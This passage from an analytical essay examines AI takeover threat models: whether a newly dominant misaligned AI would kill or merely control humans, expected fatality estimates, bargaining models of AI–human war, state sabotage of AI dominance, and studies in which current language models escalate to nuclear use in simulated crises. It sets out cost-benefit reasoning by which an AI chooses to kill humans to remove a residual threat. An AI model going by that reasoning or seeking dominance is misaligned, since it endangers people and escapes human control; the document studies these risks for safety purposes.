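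Soares defends the first of these in a footnote. Monitoring would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a competing AI while clever people tried to evade it, and he thinks killing them sounds much easier. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in the discussion below the essay. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police for every human would not take many resources compared with feeding the humans.

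Christiano's figures show how little an AI would have to care about humans to keep them alive. Suppose that the AI loses nothing by killing humans and that killing them ends the danger. Controlling them uses up a share c of everything it will ever have and leaves a chance r of losing the rest. The AI will then choose control only if it would give up more than about c + r of everything it will ever have to keep humans alive. The second and third rows of the table use invented figures for weaker AIs.

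| AI | Resources spent on control | Remaining risk | Share of its future it must be willing to give up for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful (Christiano's figures) | Below 1 in a trillion | Below 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Newly dominant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Barely dominant | 1% | 10% | 11% |

In every row, the remaining risk counts for at least ten times as much as the resources. An AI that cared slightly about humans would probably spare them if it were very powerful but might kill them if it were only just ahead of them. Christiano accepts this. He thinks a weak AI might find it hard to be sure humans were no threat "without just killing them". He estimates about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths.

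The calculation favors killing by leaving out its drawbacks for the AI. People facing extermination might use nuclear weapons, and a newly dominant AI might still need humans to run its power stations. On the other hand, the remaining risk from leaving humans alive would matter more to an AI that was as determined to keep its position as the easily satisfied AI in the earlier comparison.

If an AI is completely indifferent to humans, even the smallest advantage is enough to tip it towards killing them. Soares and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI that humans failed to align would care about humans even a little. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up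 caring slightly about the civilisation that created it.

Soares replies that his essay is only about an AI that does not care at all. He believes making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also thinks an AI that cared about something like humans might replace them with a version it preferred. This is a good objection because concern for "humans" might not include the ones already alive. But it is a claim about what AIs will value, which the argument about a rival does not support. That argument by itself supports permanent control, which would still be grim for the people living under it.

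### How many people might die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Together, these estimates give an expected death toll of about half the people then alive.

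Greenblatt thinks the most likely cause of extinction is industrial growth, in which AIs might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. He puts the chance that this would kill everyone at 15 percent, and gives a further 4 percent to AIs that actively want to kill people. If industry does not kill everyone, he expects AIs trying to gain or keep power to kill a quarter of all people on average, with about a 5 percent chance of extinction. Killing for power therefore accounts for up to about 21 percentage points of the 50, although the causes overlap.

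That figure combines killing during the takeover with killing afterwards, so we can infer little from it about how a secure AI would treat a small remaining threat. Greenblatt expects killing after a takeover mainly when the AI lacks total dominance and humans still threaten it slightly. Rome and Stalin did not need a serious threat to act, but an AI in that position would have a better reason to act than either of them had.

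An AI that cared slightly about humans would not always spare them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would delay industrial growth by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, so slight concern should prevent most deaths from industrial growth. He puts the chance of at least slight concern at 85 percent, counting AIs that might spare humans because someone else would reward them for it. One reader accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance no higher than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt doubts that slight concern would stop an AI from killing people to win or keep power. That would take a much stronger motive. He sees about a 30 percent chance that an AI would be willing to give up more than a thousandth of its resources to spare humans, which is roughly the motive that the newly dominant AI in the table would need.

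He also thinks that impatience makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from distant rewards and is readier to accept a deal. The earlier comparison of four AIs supports this. But if an impatient AI did take over, the takeover could be deadlier, because the AI might not accept even a month's delay to keep people alive.

Greenblatt describes all of this as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. The percentages are best read as showing which causes he takes seriously.

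### The danger before dominance

An AI has to become dominant before it can decide what to do about weak rivals, and others may try to stop it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the standard obstacles to a deal would be unusually large.

Disagreement about who would win could prevent a peaceful settlement. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning one. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, each expects fighting to yield 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the prize, and no peaceful split can give both sides that much.

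The commitment problem would also be severe, because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. As the declining side, humans would have a motive for preventive war, and the AI, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first. Some obvious compromises would make the problem worse. Letting the AI improve itself a little would strengthen it, and letting humans switch it off would weaken it, so either could upset the balance of power that made the deal acceptable.

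Goldstein adds that the two sides might find it hard to limit a war. Human enemies sometimes agree tacitly to spare cities or stop at a border, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. He suggests giving AIs territory or a place in democratic institutions. He also suggests measuring their capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

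Goldstein does not apply this argument to a vastly stronger AI. He compares that case to a human stepping on an anthill, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that bargaining models do not apply. His argument therefore predicts conflict while an AI is gaining dominance and leaves open what happens afterwards. However, an AI that had just survived a human attempt to destroy it would have better evidence than Cato had that its rivals were dangerous.

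States could also act against whichever country is about to control such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. As precedents for preventive action, they cite Bertrand Russell's views on the Soviet Union and American thinking about China's nuclear programme. These are weak precedents because neither led to an attack.

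In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think the danger would rise if one side's AIs were visibly improving themselves very fast, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

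The threshold formula suggests that sabotage is more likely than bombing. Suppose a state thinks it would lose 1,000 from a rival's dominance and the same from a nuclear war. If bombing data centres has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war and removes 30 percent of the risk of dominance, the state should bomb only if it thinks the rival's chance of success is above about 17 percent (50 / 300). A cyberattack that removes only 10 percent of the risk but has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war is worthwhile if the rival's chance of success is above 1 percent. Repeated sabotage could still lead to a war that neither side wanted.

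The leading state could try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises would help little if dominance were certain, because the gains from breaking them could far exceed any damage to America's reputation. Even a sincere promise might not last, since governments change and power may change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees.

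Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring dominance. A small increase in trust might then be enough to avert a preventive war. An AI that was itself close to dominance would find it harder to reassure humans. It could promise to leave them alone, but they might be unable to tell what its goals were, and it might later change those goals.

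### Current models in simulated crises

Nobody can test a dominant AI, but researchers have had current language models play the leaders of imaginary states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

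| Share of the model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, though the moves it had chosen were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

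In every game that paired a rising power with a declining one, Payne found the reasoning of preventive war, that it was better to act now before the balance shifted. This does not show that the models would think of that reasoning themselves, because the instructions supplied it in at least one game. Claude justified its attack in that game by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

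GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so other differences between them may have contributed. Even so, someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 almost passive.

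Other experiments suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of a 14-day crisis in which no model de-escalated, and another study in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decision. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

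These games resemble the Cold War more than Rome and Carthage. The two sides were rival superpowers, so no model had to decide whether to tolerate an opponent that could barely hurt it. The models also had nothing to lose, and may have been imitating the strategists and thriller writers in their training data. Still, the results suggest that training on human text can pass on human habits of strategic thought, including the fear of looking weak.

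### Do current models avoid risk?

Tests with simple gambles measure attitudes to risk more directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Several of the newest models were close to risk-neutral when the stakes were abstract tokens, apparently because they calculated the gamble's average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the most advanced models.

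The advanced models became more cautious as the sums grew. For a gamble that paid either $5 million or $15 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a sure amount about 15 percent below the average of $10 million. The discount was about 8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. At $10, the discounts ran from zero to about 10 percent. If the prize were all the model had, square-root utility would imply a discount of about 7 percent on the larger gamble and logarithmic utility about 13 percent, so the discounts on the larger gamble are in the range used in the earlier calculations.

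An AI can choose the cautious option without disliking risk. In one scenario, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or only 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14. It explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its mistakes. If that explanation is accurate, Opus 5 was turning down power, while the cautious AI we worried about earlier would try to keep it. O'Neill's warning about inferring leaders' attitudes to risk from their choices applies here too. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated independence as a quantity to maximise and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34.

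Other studies reach different conclusions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was risk-averse, and that further training could precisely set one model's risk attitude to a chosen target. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most models kept the same risk attitude relative to one another across three very different tasks, including steering a drone and allocating medical care. Differences in the questions may explain some of the disagreement. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older GPT models were more cautious when they saw each choice separately or had to answer without explaining their reasoning, both of which make the average harder to calculate.

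Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own. Their gambles also had only even odds, while a dominant AI would be deciding how much to give up to remove a very small chance of ruin. A model that averages outcomes correctly at 50 percent odds might still overreact to a 1 percent chance, as people do. Nor did the gambles measure patience, which affected how the imagined AIs treated a weak rival more than moderate risk aversion did.
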